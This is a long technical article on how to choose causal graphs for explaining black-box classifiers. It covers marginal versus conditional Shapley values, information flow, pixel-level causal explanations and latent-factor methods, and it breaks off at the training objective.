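# Choosing a causal graph to explain a classifier

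## Classifiers, causal graphs and the three rules

A causal explanation of a classifier identifies which aspects of the data change the classifier's output, rather than merely correlate with it. Building one requires first choosing a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what among the data, the factors behind the data and the output. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) proposed three rules for that choice. Other researchers have drawn different graphs for much the same purpose.

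The classifier is a function f that takes a piece of data, such as an image or a row of a table, and assigns a probability to each of several classes. Developers usually fit f to labelled examples, and the result is often a neural network whose internal numbers have no evident meaning. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* that typically only the inputs and outputs of such a "black box" model have an interpretation that a person can use.

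A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour, constructed after training without changing the model. It may be global, covering the classifier's behaviour in general, or local, covering its output for one input. Some methods fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the classifier. Others shade the influential pixels of an image, or search for a small change to the input that would flip the output. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) require an explanation to be both understandable and faithful to the model. They warn that these demands can conflict, because people may find an explanation easier to understand when it confirms what they already believed. Tull and colleagues cite a critic of post-hoc explanation, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions on bail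 or loans call for models with a transparent structure from the start.

### Why an explanation asks about causes

Suppose a classifier outputs "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray and a doctor asks why. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most authors in philosophy and cognitive science read every why-question as contrastive, meaning that it asks why P rather than Q, even if nobody mentions Q. The doctor may want to know why the output was "pneumonia" rather than "healthy". A minority holds that some why-questions are about a plain fact and call for an unbroken causal chain leading up to it. The answer has to cite causes on either reading.

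*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) gives the philosophical argument at more length. Influential 20th-century accounts treated explanation as logical deduction from laws, or as probabilistic reasoning. Neither accounts for the asymmetry of explanation. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, given the position of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height, even though one can calculate either from the other. These accounts also fail to exclude irrelevant facts. For example, the fact that nobody watered a rock does not explain why it is not alive.

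Sani and colleagues therefore adopt the philosopher James Woodward's theory that an explanation answers a question about what would have been different. One variable helps explain another if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on the first changes the probability distribution of the second. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues apply the same idea to classifiers, where an aspect of the data helps explain the output if changing it while holding the other aspects fixed changes the output.

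Karimi (2026), in *Position*, goes further, claiming that the true causal model of the relevant system is both necessary and sufficient for accurate and complete explanations. Sufficiency is less surprising than it sounds, since Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts. The more modest point does not depend on that definition, because it rests on the fact that correlation is symmetric, while a question about why an output occurred is not.

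### Causal graphs, interventions and information

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to one of its direct effects. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes, since adding an intermediate variable can turn one arrow into two.

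A structural causal model adds, for every variable, a function that computes it from its parents and a noise term. In the notation of Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, with the arguments in a different order,

xᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ, εᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents and εᵢ for influences from outside the model. In the standard case the noise terms are independent of one another, and the probability of a whole set of values is then a product with one factor per variable:

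p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | paᵢ).

When we observe X, p(y | x) is the distribution of Y among the cases where X happened to take the value x. When we intervene, we set X to x from outside, which cuts the arrows into X, and p(y | do(x)) is the resulting distribution of Y. In the product above, an intervention deletes the factor for X and sets X to x in the other factors, which otherwise stay the same.

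Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with an espresso machine. While the machine's barometer works, its reading is good evidence of the pressure in the boiler. Breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero does not change the pressure. So p(pressure | reading) differs from p(pressure), but p(pressure | do(reading)) equals p(pressure).

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, as C is in A ← C → B. It can make them correlate even though neither affects the other, or distort their correlation when one does affect the other. In another example from Kaddour and colleagues, a doctor gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to fairly healthy patients. The treatments work equally well, but patients who receive the expensive ones have worse outcomes because initial health affects both the prescription and the result.

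Observed data alone often cannot show which way an arrow points. Rain makes pavements slippery, but p(rain) p(slippery | rain) and p(slippery) p(rain | slippery) are the same joint distribution, so a graph with the arrow reversed fits the observations equally well. The two graphs have the same statistical structure, which is the pattern of dependence in observed data. They differ in functional structure, which is the set of mechanisms that determine what an intervention would change. The reversed graph wrongly implies that wetting the pavement with a hose would affect the chance of rain.

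Mutual information measures, in bits, how much observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(U; V) = Σ p(u, v) log₂ [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ],

with the sum over all pairs of values. A fair coin toss and a perfect record of it share one bit. As Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, note, mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are statistically independent. It is also symmetric, so it cannot by itself distinguish cause from effect.

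Information flow, which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani introduced in 2008, replaces the observational distributions with interventional ones:

I(U → V) = Σᵤ p(u) Σᵥ p(v | do(u)) log₂ [ p(v | do(u)) / Σᵤ′ p(u′) p(v | do(u′)) ].

For the espresso machine, the mutual information between reading and pressure is positive, but the information flow from reading to pressure is zero. Forcing the needle to any position leaves the distribution of pressure unchanged, so every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0. The information flow from pressure to reading equals the mutual information if nothing confounds the two.

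### The object, the input and the two labels

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate symbols for the true features of an object and for the input X that the algorithm receives, which discussions of classifiers easily confuse. In ordinary use the two have the same values, but an experimenter can feed the algorithm a value that the object never had. For example, typing a higher salary into a loan form changes the input but not the applicant's pay.

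The gap is wider for images, where the input is pixels but people reason in terms of concepts, which are human-named attributes such as "effusion in the lung". Sani and colleagues work with chest X-rays on which a radiologist has marked effusion, pneumothorax and pneumonia. The classifier receives only the pixels, not these annotations, so a graph with arrows from the annotated findings to the output is a deliberately coarse approximation of the classifier's computation.

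The true label Y is the property that the developers trained the classifier to predict, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The prediction Ŷ = f(X) is the classifier's output, which may be wrong. Bjøru and colleagues point out that the input always causes the prediction but rarely causes the true label. The label often causes the input, as when a disease produces a shadow on an X-ray. In other cases, the label and the input share a common cause.

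A classifier can predict Y well and still be a poor guide to changing it. Tull and colleagues imagine a model that gives a person a 15% chance of a stroke within five years, based on age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index, and they stipulate that 15% is the true probability for someone with those features. An explanation method then scores how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The scores may describe the model well, but Tull and colleagues think it would be foolish to use them to choose how to reduce the risk. Changing one feature in a real person may change others, and the model may rely on a correlation that has no causal basis.

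Both Janzing and colleagues and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues write Y for the classifier's output. Below, Y is always the true label and Ŷ is always the output, including in formulas from those two papers.

### An X-ray example

We will use an invented example throughout. Each patient comes from one of two hospitals, H = 0 or H = 1, with equal probability. The disease Y is present with probability 0.8 if H = 1 and 0.2 if H = 0. H stands for a hospital together with the district it serves, so local conditions can make H a cause of Y. Each X-ray shows an opacity O, which equals Y, and a hospital marker M stamped on the film, which equals H. The classifier receives X = (O, M) and outputs Ŷ = M.

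As a structural causal model, with ε a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the example reads:

- H is the result of a fair coin toss.
- Y := 1 if ε < 0.2 + 0.6H, and 0 otherwise.
- O := Y and M := H.
- Ŷ := M.

The graph has arrows from H to Y, from H to M, from Y to O, and from M to Ŷ. There is no arrow from O to Ŷ, because the classifier ignores the opacity, and none between Y and Ŷ. The true label and the prediction still agree in 80% of cases because H is a common cause of both. A hospital that checked only the accuracy would conclude that the classifier is moderately good at detecting disease, although it actually detects hospital markers.

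### The rules of 2020

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues state their rules as principles for selecting the DAG, each with a one-sentence reason. In plain words, they are:

1. The graph should describe the functional structure of the data and not simply its statistical structure. This allows one to treat the graph as a structural causal model and to interpret the explanations causally.
2. The explanation should come from the classifier's output Ŷ, not from the true label Y. The aim is to understand what the classifier does, not the classes themselves.
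3. The graph should contain a causal path from X to Ŷ, direct or indirect. This keeps the causal model in line with how the classifier actually works, as a function from inputs to outputs.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use "functional" as a synonym for "causal", but Raskutti and colleagues give the two words different meanings. In their usage, a feature is functionally irrelevant if the prediction function f never depends on it, which is a property of f alone. A feature is causally irrelevant if intervening on it leaves the distribution of the response unchanged, which depends on the whole causal system around the feature.

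In the X-ray example, the first rule forbids reversing the arrow from H to M, even though the reversed arrow would fit the observed data equally well. The second makes Ŷ the variable to explain, and the arrow from M to Ŷ satisfies the third. The rules do not determine whether the graph should include variables upstream of the input, such as the hospital, or how such variables should relate to one another.

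Researchers have taken four views on what to draw in the graph and what to explain. Janzing and colleagues treat inputs as causes of the output within the technical system and take no position on causes outside the computer. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues add latent factors as causes of the input. These are unobserved variables that a model learns from data, and each controls one aspect of the input. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, add the real-world causal relations among the features but still explain the prediction. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that purposes such as correcting models or making scientific discoveries require information about the true label and the process that generated the data, in addition to an explanation of the model function.

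## The classifier as the mechanism from input to prediction

The simplest graph for explaining a classifier has one arrow from each input to the prediction Ŷ. The classifier f is then the function that computes Ŷ from its parents. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) treats the trained model as the structural causal model in this way. The features are the causal model's first nodes, the layers of a neural network are intermediate nodes, and the output comes last.

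Few other causal models are as well supported as this one. An epidemiologist who draws an arrow from diet to heart disease must infer it from incomplete data, and an unmeasured confounder may make that inference wrong. Somebody with access to a classifier can set its inputs to any values, observe the output and repeat the experiment at will. Nothing confounds the result, because a deterministic classifier's output depends only on its inputs. Bertossi (2026) notes in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* that interventions on a black box require only its input/output relation.

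### Why the graph needs a path to the outcome

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues include the path from X to Ŷ because it reflects how a classifier operates. A more practical reason is that every causal score is zero without a path.

Let W be the outcome that the explanation concerns, and suppose that no directed path leads from X to W. The ancestors of W are the variables from which a directed path does lead to W. In the product formula for a causal graph, the factors of all variables other than W and its ancestors sum to one and drop out, so the distribution of W depends only on the factors that remain. X is not an ancestor of W. Nor can X be a parent of W or of one of W's ancestors, since that would make X an ancestor too. An intervention on X therefore leaves every remaining factor as it was, and

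P(W | do(x)) = P(W) for every value x.

Every logarithm in the information flow from X to W is then log₂ 1 = 0. Any other score that compares the outcome under different settings of X is zero for the same reason, whatever the classifier does.

The X-ray example shows how the two possible outcome nodes differ. The table gives the probability of disease and of a positive prediction when we observe the hospital marker M and when we set it ourselves.

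| | P(Y = 1) | P(Ŷ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| M observed to be 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| M observed to be 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| M set to 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| M set to 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Changing the marker on a film doesn't affect whether the patient has the disease, so the disease rate stays at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The mutual information between M and Y is about 0.28 bits, but the information flow from M to Y is zero. The prediction does change, from 0 to 1, and the information flow from M to Ŷ is 1 bit. An analyst who put Y in the outcome node would conclude that the marker has no effect, even though it is the only input the classifier uses.

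### When the label causes the input

In many tasks, the true label Y is a cause of the input X. For example, when a person decides to write a 3, that intention causes the pen strokes, which determine the pixels of the scanned image. If the label is the digit the writer intended, the arrow runs from Y to X. A researcher who uses Y as the outcome node must either draw a false arrow from X to Y or draw the correct arrow and have no causal path from the input to the outcome.

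If we add strokes to the scan until the 3 looks like an 8, the classifier's prediction will probably change, but the writer's intention will not. Similarly, in the X-ray example, every patient whose film shows an opacity O has the disease, so P(Y = 1 | O = 1) = 1, but painting an opacity onto a film does not make the patient ill, so P(Y = 1 | do(O = 1)) = 0.5.

Other labels are affected by the features. Exercise habits, for example, affect the risk of a stroke, so a graph with the true label as its outcome can contain a path from the real features to that outcome. But the mechanism along that path is human physiology, and the classifier plays no part in it. Requiring a path from the features to the outcome therefore cannot replace the rule that the outcome should be Ŷ.

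### Indirect paths and inputs without influence

The path may pass through other variables. In the X-ray example, the hospital H affects Ŷ only through the marker, but setting H to 1 still sets Ŷ to 1. Adding a neural network's layers to a graph replaces direct arrows from the inputs with longer paths, without changing what the classifier computes.

A path is necessary for influence but does not guarantee it. Before examining the hospital's classifier, a cautious analyst would draw arrows to Ŷ from both O and M, because f receives both. Experiments would then show that setting O does not change Ŷ. Similarly, in the graph that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use, a path runs from every latent factor to the output, but some factors change the input in ways that the classifier ignores.

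An input can influence the prediction even if changing it alone has no effect. Bertossi describes a classifier with four binary inputs that assigns the label 0 to the input (1, 0, 0, 1). Changing the first value alone flips the label. Changing the second alone does not, and neither does changing the third and fourth together, but changing all three does. Bertossi scores each feature's responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes the feature needs to flip the label. The first feature scores 1, and the second scores 1/3 if no smaller set of accompanying changes is enough.

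### Real features and the inputs plugged into the algorithm

Janzing and colleagues explain what it means to intervene on the inputs when the features correlate. In their graph, an object's real features, X̃₁, …, X̃ₙ, may affect one another or share causes in any way. Each X̃ⱼ has an arrow to the corresponding input Xⱼ, and the inputs have arrows to Ŷ.

Suppose we set the inputs in some subset T to the values x_T. This cuts the arrows that run into those inputs from their real features. The object itself does not change, because no path leads from an input back to the object. The inputs outside T, written X_T̄, go on copying their real features and keep their usual joint distribution. Hence

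E[Ŷ | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_T̄)].

The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. To estimate it for a given film, one keeps the values in T, replaces the others with those of randomly chosen patients, one patient at a time, and averages the classifier's outputs. Taking each set of replacement values from a single patient preserves the correlations among them but breaks their correlation with the values in T.

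The conditional expectation, E[f(X) | X_T = x_T], instead averages f(X) over only the cases where X_T happened to equal x_T. It can shift because the other inputs in those cases differ from the average, even if the inputs in T have no effect on the prediction.

The derivation requires no knowledge of how the real features relate. The marginal expectation is the same whether a loan applicant's salary affects their savings or education affects both. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues do require such knowledge.

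### Two kinds of Shapley value

The difference between marginal and conditional expectations matters most for Shapley values, a widely used way to divide a prediction among features. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its players. Let v(T) be the value that the players in T would earn without the others. The Shapley value of player j is

φⱼ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ],

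where the sum runs over all subsets T that exclude j. In other words, the players join one at a time in random order, and φⱼ is the average change in value when j joins. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list the properties that single out this division. The shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally receive equal shares, a player who never adds anything receives zero, and the shares from two games add when one combines the games.

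To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and the prediction as the earnings. The scores then add up to the difference between f(x) and the average prediction. But a classifier needs a value for every feature, so we have to define v(T) for when only the features in T are present. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the SHAP software in 2017, defined it as the conditional expectation. Since that is hard to compute, their software used the marginal expectation instead, on the assumption that the features are independent.

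Aas and colleagues saw the substitution as a source of error and developed better estimates of the conditional expectation. They argue that v(T) should resemble the prediction when we know only the features in T, and that the conditional expectation is the best guess at that prediction under squared error. Janzing and colleagues instead conclude that SHAP's approximation was already the right quantity, and that replacing it with better estimates of the conditional expectation makes the scores worse.

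Their central example has two binary features that always agree, each pair of values (0, 0) and (1, 1) occurring half the time. The function is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it never uses x₂. With two features, the score of the second is

φ₂ = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({1})].

Under either definition, v(∅) = ½ and v({1}) = v({1, 2}) = x₁, but the definitions differ in v({2}). Conditioning on x₂ reveals x₁, so v({2}) = x₂ = x₁ and φ₂ = x₁/2 − 1/4. The unused feature therefore scores 1/4 or −1/4, the same as the only feature the classifier uses. Intervening on x₂ reveals nothing about x₁, so v({2}) stays at ½ and φ₂ = 0.

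This does not contradict the property that a player who adds nothing receives zero. That property applies to v, not directly to f, and conditioning makes v depend on the second feature even though f does not.

The X-ray classifier shows the same effect with weaker correlation. For a film with O = 1 and M = 1, conditional Shapley values assign 0.15 to the opacity and 0.35 to the marker, while marginal Shapley values assign 0 and 0.5. A hospital that used the conditional values would wrongly believe that its classifier relies partly on the opacity.

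Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, had already observed that the choice of distribution changes the character of the scores as well as their size. Janzing and colleagues credit them with finding that conditioning can reward an unused feature, but reject their criticism that, for f = X₁ + X₂, two features with the same value can receive different scores even though f treats them alike. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable because the scores explain how far the output departs from its average, and a feature whose value is further from its own average contributes more to that departure.

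### Simulations and the activity data

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two kinds of score in simulations. They used linear functions, f(x) = α₀ + Σ αⱼxⱼ, and took αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the correct score for feature j. The first simulation had three features drawn from a Gaussian distribution with random correlations. In each of 1,000 runs, they set one coefficient to zero and drew the other two at random. The second had ten features, three with zero coefficients. The marginal scores were closer to the correct ones, and were most precise for the features the function did not use.

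Janzing and colleagues also tested real data, using 10,299 smartphone recordings of people's daily activities, with 561 features each. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. The features correlate because the activity is a common cause of them. They estimated the conditional expectations by giving more weight to similar recordings, and the conditional scores were again further from the coefficients.

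These results are less independent of the argument than they look, because the benchmark is itself the marginal Shapley value. For a linear function, that value equals αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) however the features are correlated, so marginal scores can differ from the benchmark only through estimation error. The tests measure how far conditional scores depart from the coefficients, but a defender of conditioning could accept those measurements and reject the benchmark.

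### Inputs that never occur

An intervention on some inputs can produce a combination that no real object has. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the other two. Setting the first two while drawing the third from other records will almost always break that relation. The model was not trained on such inputs, but its outputs on them still enter the scores. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives an example with images. If a classifier tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog", then blacking out pixels to explain a picture of a dog will partly measure that tendency.

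*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tested how much harm this does. The data manifold is the region of input space where real data lie. The experiment used 10,000 synthetic records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden binary value, while in the other 1% the first five features took the opposite value. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, so the correct explanation of an outlier was that its first five features broke the usual pattern. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not receive the five largest scores. Marginal Shapley values were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values were wrong far less often.

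This happened because the explanation method mixed records, and combining parts of two normal records often produces an outlier. The detector was therefore reacting to anomalies that the method had created. The marginal scores described the detector's response to those mixtures, but someone who asks why a record stands out wants a comparison with ordinary records.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then retrained it not to depend on the entry for sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores hardly changed. Frye and colleagues regard the zero score as a failure, since a network that infers sex from other entries can be just as biased.

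That conclusion depends on what the auditor wants to know. Zero is the right answer for the retrained network if the question is whether editing the entry for sex would change the output, but the conditional score is more useful for judging whether the output carries information about sex. Frye and colleagues themselves describe conditional scores as measuring dependence on the information in a feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026) add in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two definitions agree only if the features are independent, and that asking which of two conflicting scores is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers.

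Conditioning has a serious drawback for a causal explanation of the classifier, though. Frye and colleagues showed that as a classifier's probabilities approach the true probabilities of the label, the conditional v(T) approaches P(y | x_T), which does not contain f. To check this, they trained a model to predict LSD use from ten binary features, then trained 1,024 more models, one for each subset of the features. The original model's conditional scores matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature. When a classifier matches the true probabilities, its scores describe which features predict the label, and they would be the same for any other classifier that matched them, whichever inputs it used.

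Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because conditioning has practical problems too. It requires estimates for all 2ᵈ subsets of d features. The scores also depend on which features count as players. If feature C is an exact copy of feature B, listing C as a separate feature changes the score of an unrelated feature A, even if the versions of the model with and without C agree on every real record.

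Two of the three researchers who made the original case for marginal expectations later changed the method to meet the objection. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the intervention but discard combinations outside a chosen region Z, such as the data manifold:

v(T) = E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T), X ∈ Z].

Taufiq and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a true function that depended only on the first. Conditional scores ranked the second feature above the first for more than 30% of the 500 test points, the restricted scores did so for 4%, and the ordinary marginal scores never did. The researchers then altered the function only outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. The marginal scores now ranked the second feature higher for more than half of the points, compared with about 10% for the restricted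 scores.

They also built a classifier that used only race to classify realistic records from 6,172 defendants in Florida, but used two irrelevant columns for unrealistic records. Marginal scores ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. The restricted scores ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first.

The restriction trades causal accuracy for robustness, as Taufiq and colleagues describe. The example with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ shows how much accuracy can be lost. If Z contains only the combinations that occur, then x₁ must equal x₂, so setting x₂ again reveals x₁, and the unused feature again gets a score of x₁/2 − 1/4. When features are nearly inseparable, no method can both avoid unrealistic inputs and tell the features' effects apart. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues consider changes to the data meaningful only if the new combination occurs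 naturally, so they intervene on latent factors rather than directly on the inputs.

### Image classifiers as two-layer causal models

Hana Chockler, David Kelly and their colleagues have done the most to develop the simplest graph for images. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) build a separate causal model for each image. Each pixel has a binary variable for whether it is visible or masked, for example by a fixed colour. Each of these variables has an arrow to a single output variable, which records whether the classifier still assigns the original label. The model has depth two, with one layer of causes, one layer of effects and no arrows between pixels.

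A sufficient explanation is a set of pixels, none of them superfluous, that preserves the label when the rest of the image is masked. A necessary explanation is a set of pixels, again with none superfluous, that changes the label when masked. A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary. Kelly and Chockler prove that their causal explanations are equivalent to a kind of explanation from formal logic, which previously required strong assumptions about the classifier.

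Kelly and Chockler's examples show why sufficiency alone is a weak standard. A small patch of one photograph was enough for the label "ladybug", but revealing a few more pixels changed the label to a young newt. The classifier labelled the whole photograph "ladybug". In a photograph of a washbasin, a sufficient patch kept the right label, but the classifier's confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore add versions that require a minimum confidence, or that must hold under several ways of masking. Using several ways of masking offers some protection against quirks in the classifier's response to one masking colour.

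Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar because of the scene they show, so their similarity doesn't require arrows between them in the graph. Changing one pixel in an image file doesn't change its neighbours, just as intervening on one input in Janzing and colleagues' graph doesn't change the other inputs.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, apply the same model to brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. For an image that the classifier labels healthy, they find a similar image with a positive label, take pixel values from that image's explanation, and shift a small patch of the healthy image towards those values until the label flips. In tests on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images, they report that the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from image-generating models. They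 argue that an altered scan need not be medically plausible if the aim is to audit the classifier, since a label that flips to "disease" after a trivial change is a fault that an audit should find. A doctor who wants to see how the disease would look, however, needs a plausible image.

Omitting arrows between inputs is harder to justify for data other than images. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) uses a depth-two model for classifiers that compute logical formulas, whose variables really are independent. Their tool came closer than its rivals to the exact responsibility scores, though it was also designed to approximate them. They warn that for tabular or spectral data, assuming independence is only an approximation and may give inaccurate results.

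How much the warning matters depends on the intervention. A bank employee can change the income entry in a loan application without changing any other entry, so the model accurately describes edits to the form. But an applicant who takes a better-paid job may also change their working hours, address and savings. Mothilal and colleagues, who make the same independence assumption, accept that advice on how to get a different decision must account for such dependencies.

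## A graph from latent factors to the prediction

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who learns that the bank would have approved his loan if he had made a negative number of late payments. Their latent factors are meant to prevent such advice. A generative model, a program that produces new data resembling real data, learns the factors from a dataset. The explanation shows how the data and the prediction change as one factor changes.

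### The graph and its two groups of factors

The K causal factors, α, should have a large influence on the prediction. The L noncausal factors, β, account for the remaining variation in the data. A generative map g turns values of α and β into a piece of data, and the classifier f turns the data into a prediction. The graph is

(α, β) → X → Ŷ,

with no arrows among the factors and no causes above them.

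Each of the three rules determines part of this graph. The second rule makes Ŷ the last node, and the third requires the path from X to Ŷ, whose mechanism is f. Under the first rule, the arrows run from the factors to X, with mechanism g, so setting a factor changes the image that g produces. Arrows from X to the factors could describe the same joint distribution, and the method does train a network that estimates the factors from an image, but changing such an estimate would not change the image.

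The three rules do not require the factors to be independent, so a graph with arrows among the factors could also satisfy them. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues make the factors independent by drawing each from its own standard normal distribution. They argue that this makes the explanation more economical and easier to interpret. It also simplifies their measure of causal influence.

The graph also cannot show which factors are causal. Neither α nor β has parents, and both have arrows into X and lie on a path to Ŷ. They differ only in that f uses the features of X that α controls and ignores those that β controls. In the paper's example, one factor controls an object's colour and another its shape, and the classifier detects colour. Changing the shape changes the picture but not the prediction, so shape belongs in β. If the classifier detected shape, the graph would look the same, but shape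 would belong in α and colour in β.

### Choosing a measure of influence

Sorting factors into α and β requires a measure of how strongly α influences Ŷ. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues require this measure to capture every functional dependence, including nonlinear ones, and to work for indirect influence, since α affects Ŷ only through X.

The average causal effect is the usual choice in studies with a treatment and a control group. For a factor with two settings, it is the difference between the mean outcomes:

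ACE = E[Ŷ | do(α = 1)] − E[Ŷ | do(α = 0)].

Suppose a classifier has three classes, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Setting α to 0 always produces class 1, while setting it to 1 produces classes 0 and 2 equally often. The mean prediction is 1 in both cases, so the average causal effect is zero, although α determines whether the prediction is class 1. Analysis of variance, which measures how much the means vary between settings, also gives zero. If α is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its information flow to the prediction Ŷ is 1 bit.

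Computing a separate effect for each class would fix this example but not all others. A classifier might output "abnormal" for both very small and very large hearts, so comparing the two extremes would show no effect of size. Information flow compares the distribution of predictions across all values of the factor, so it detects this effect.

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006, a preprint of their 2008 paper) gives an example of how this differs from measuring correlation. Let A and B each copy a fair coin W, and let Z be 1 if A and B differ and 0 otherwise. A and B share 1 bit of mutual information, but the information flow from A to B is zero because setting A does not affect B. Without intervention, Z is always 0, so we can't see any link between W and Z by observation alone. But if we intervene to hold B fixed, Z depends on W, and the information flow from W to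 Z is 1 bit. Ay and Polani call this the flow "imposing" B.

Information flow can also miss an influence. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) consider an output that is 1 exactly when two independent fair coins differ. Whichever way we set one coin, the output is 1 half the time, so the average causal effect is zero even though each coin matters once we know the other. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite this paper when rejecting the average causal effect. But the information flow from a single coin is zero for the same reason, and Janzing and colleagues use closely related examples to criticise information flow.

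The problem is smaller for a group of factors than for a single factor. If both coins belong to α, their joint information flow to the output is 1 bit. If one coin is in α and the other in β, a variant that holds β fixed finds the missing influence. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that for independent factors

I(α; Ŷ | β) = I(α; Ŷ) + I(α; β | Ŷ).

In the coin example, the first term on the right is 0 and the second is 1 bit, because anyone who knows the output can infer one coin from the other. The paper illustrates the second term with paintings at an auction that sell because they are beautiful or historically important. Even if the two qualities are independent, a sold painting is more likely to be beautiful if it has no historical value. The paper keeps the simpler measure for its main method, partly because its authors don't expect learned factors to match such meaningful qualities.

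### Why information flow equals mutual information here

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues show that, in this graph, the information flow from α to Ŷ equals the mutual information between α and Ŷ. The proof compares setting α with observing it.

The graph gives the joint distribution

p(α, β, x, ŷ) = p(α) p(β) p(x | α, β) p(ŷ | x).

Intervening on α deletes the factor p(α) and leaves the others unchanged. Averaging over β and x then gives

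p(ŷ | do(α)) = ∫∫ p(β) p(x | α, β) p(ŷ | x) dx dβ.

Observing α instead gives

p(ŷ | α) = ∫∫ p(β | α) p(x | α, β) p(ŷ | x) dx dβ.

The formula for p(ŷ | α) differs from the one for p(ŷ | do(α)) only in having p(β | α) in place of p(β). The proof needs the independence of α and β at this step, because it gives p(β | α) = p(β) and therefore p(ŷ | do(α)) = p(ŷ | α) for every value of α.

We can now put the observational probabilities into the formula for information flow, with integrals over α instead of sums because α is continuous. The denominator inside the logarithm becomes ∫ p(α′) p(ŷ | α′) dα′, which is p(ŷ). What remains is

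∫ p(α) Σ p(ŷ | α) log [ p(ŷ | α) / p(ŷ) ] dα = I(α; Ŷ).

The published proof reaches the same result using a rule from Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting interventional probabilities. We can replace setting α with observing it if α and Ŷ are independent after we delete the arrows leaving α. This condition holds in this graph because those arrows are the only connection between α and Ŷ.

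The equality fails if α has a parent that also affects Ŷ by another route. Suppose α copies β, and the classifier responds only to the part of the image that β controls. If β is a fair coin flip, α and Ŷ share 1 bit of mutual information, but setting α does not change Ŷ. A hidden common cause of α and β can have the same effect. An arrow from α to β is less harmful because, if α still has no parents, setting α remains equivalent to observing it. However, the measure then includes α's influence through β.

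*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) makes the same point about the noise terms of a structural causal model. The distinction between observing and intervening does not matter for these terms because their relation to the observed variables is always causal and unconfounded. The factors α and β are also at the top of their graph.

The equality also addresses two general complaints that *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) makes about information flow. First, an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the measure describes the undisturbed system. Second, the flow from several variables need not split into a sum of contributions. Here, setting α to values drawn from its usual distribution leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Mutual information also obeys a chain rule, so the total for two factors equals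 the value for the first plus the value for the second given the first.

### Training the explanation

The method searches for the generative map g that maximises

C(α, Ŷ) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)),

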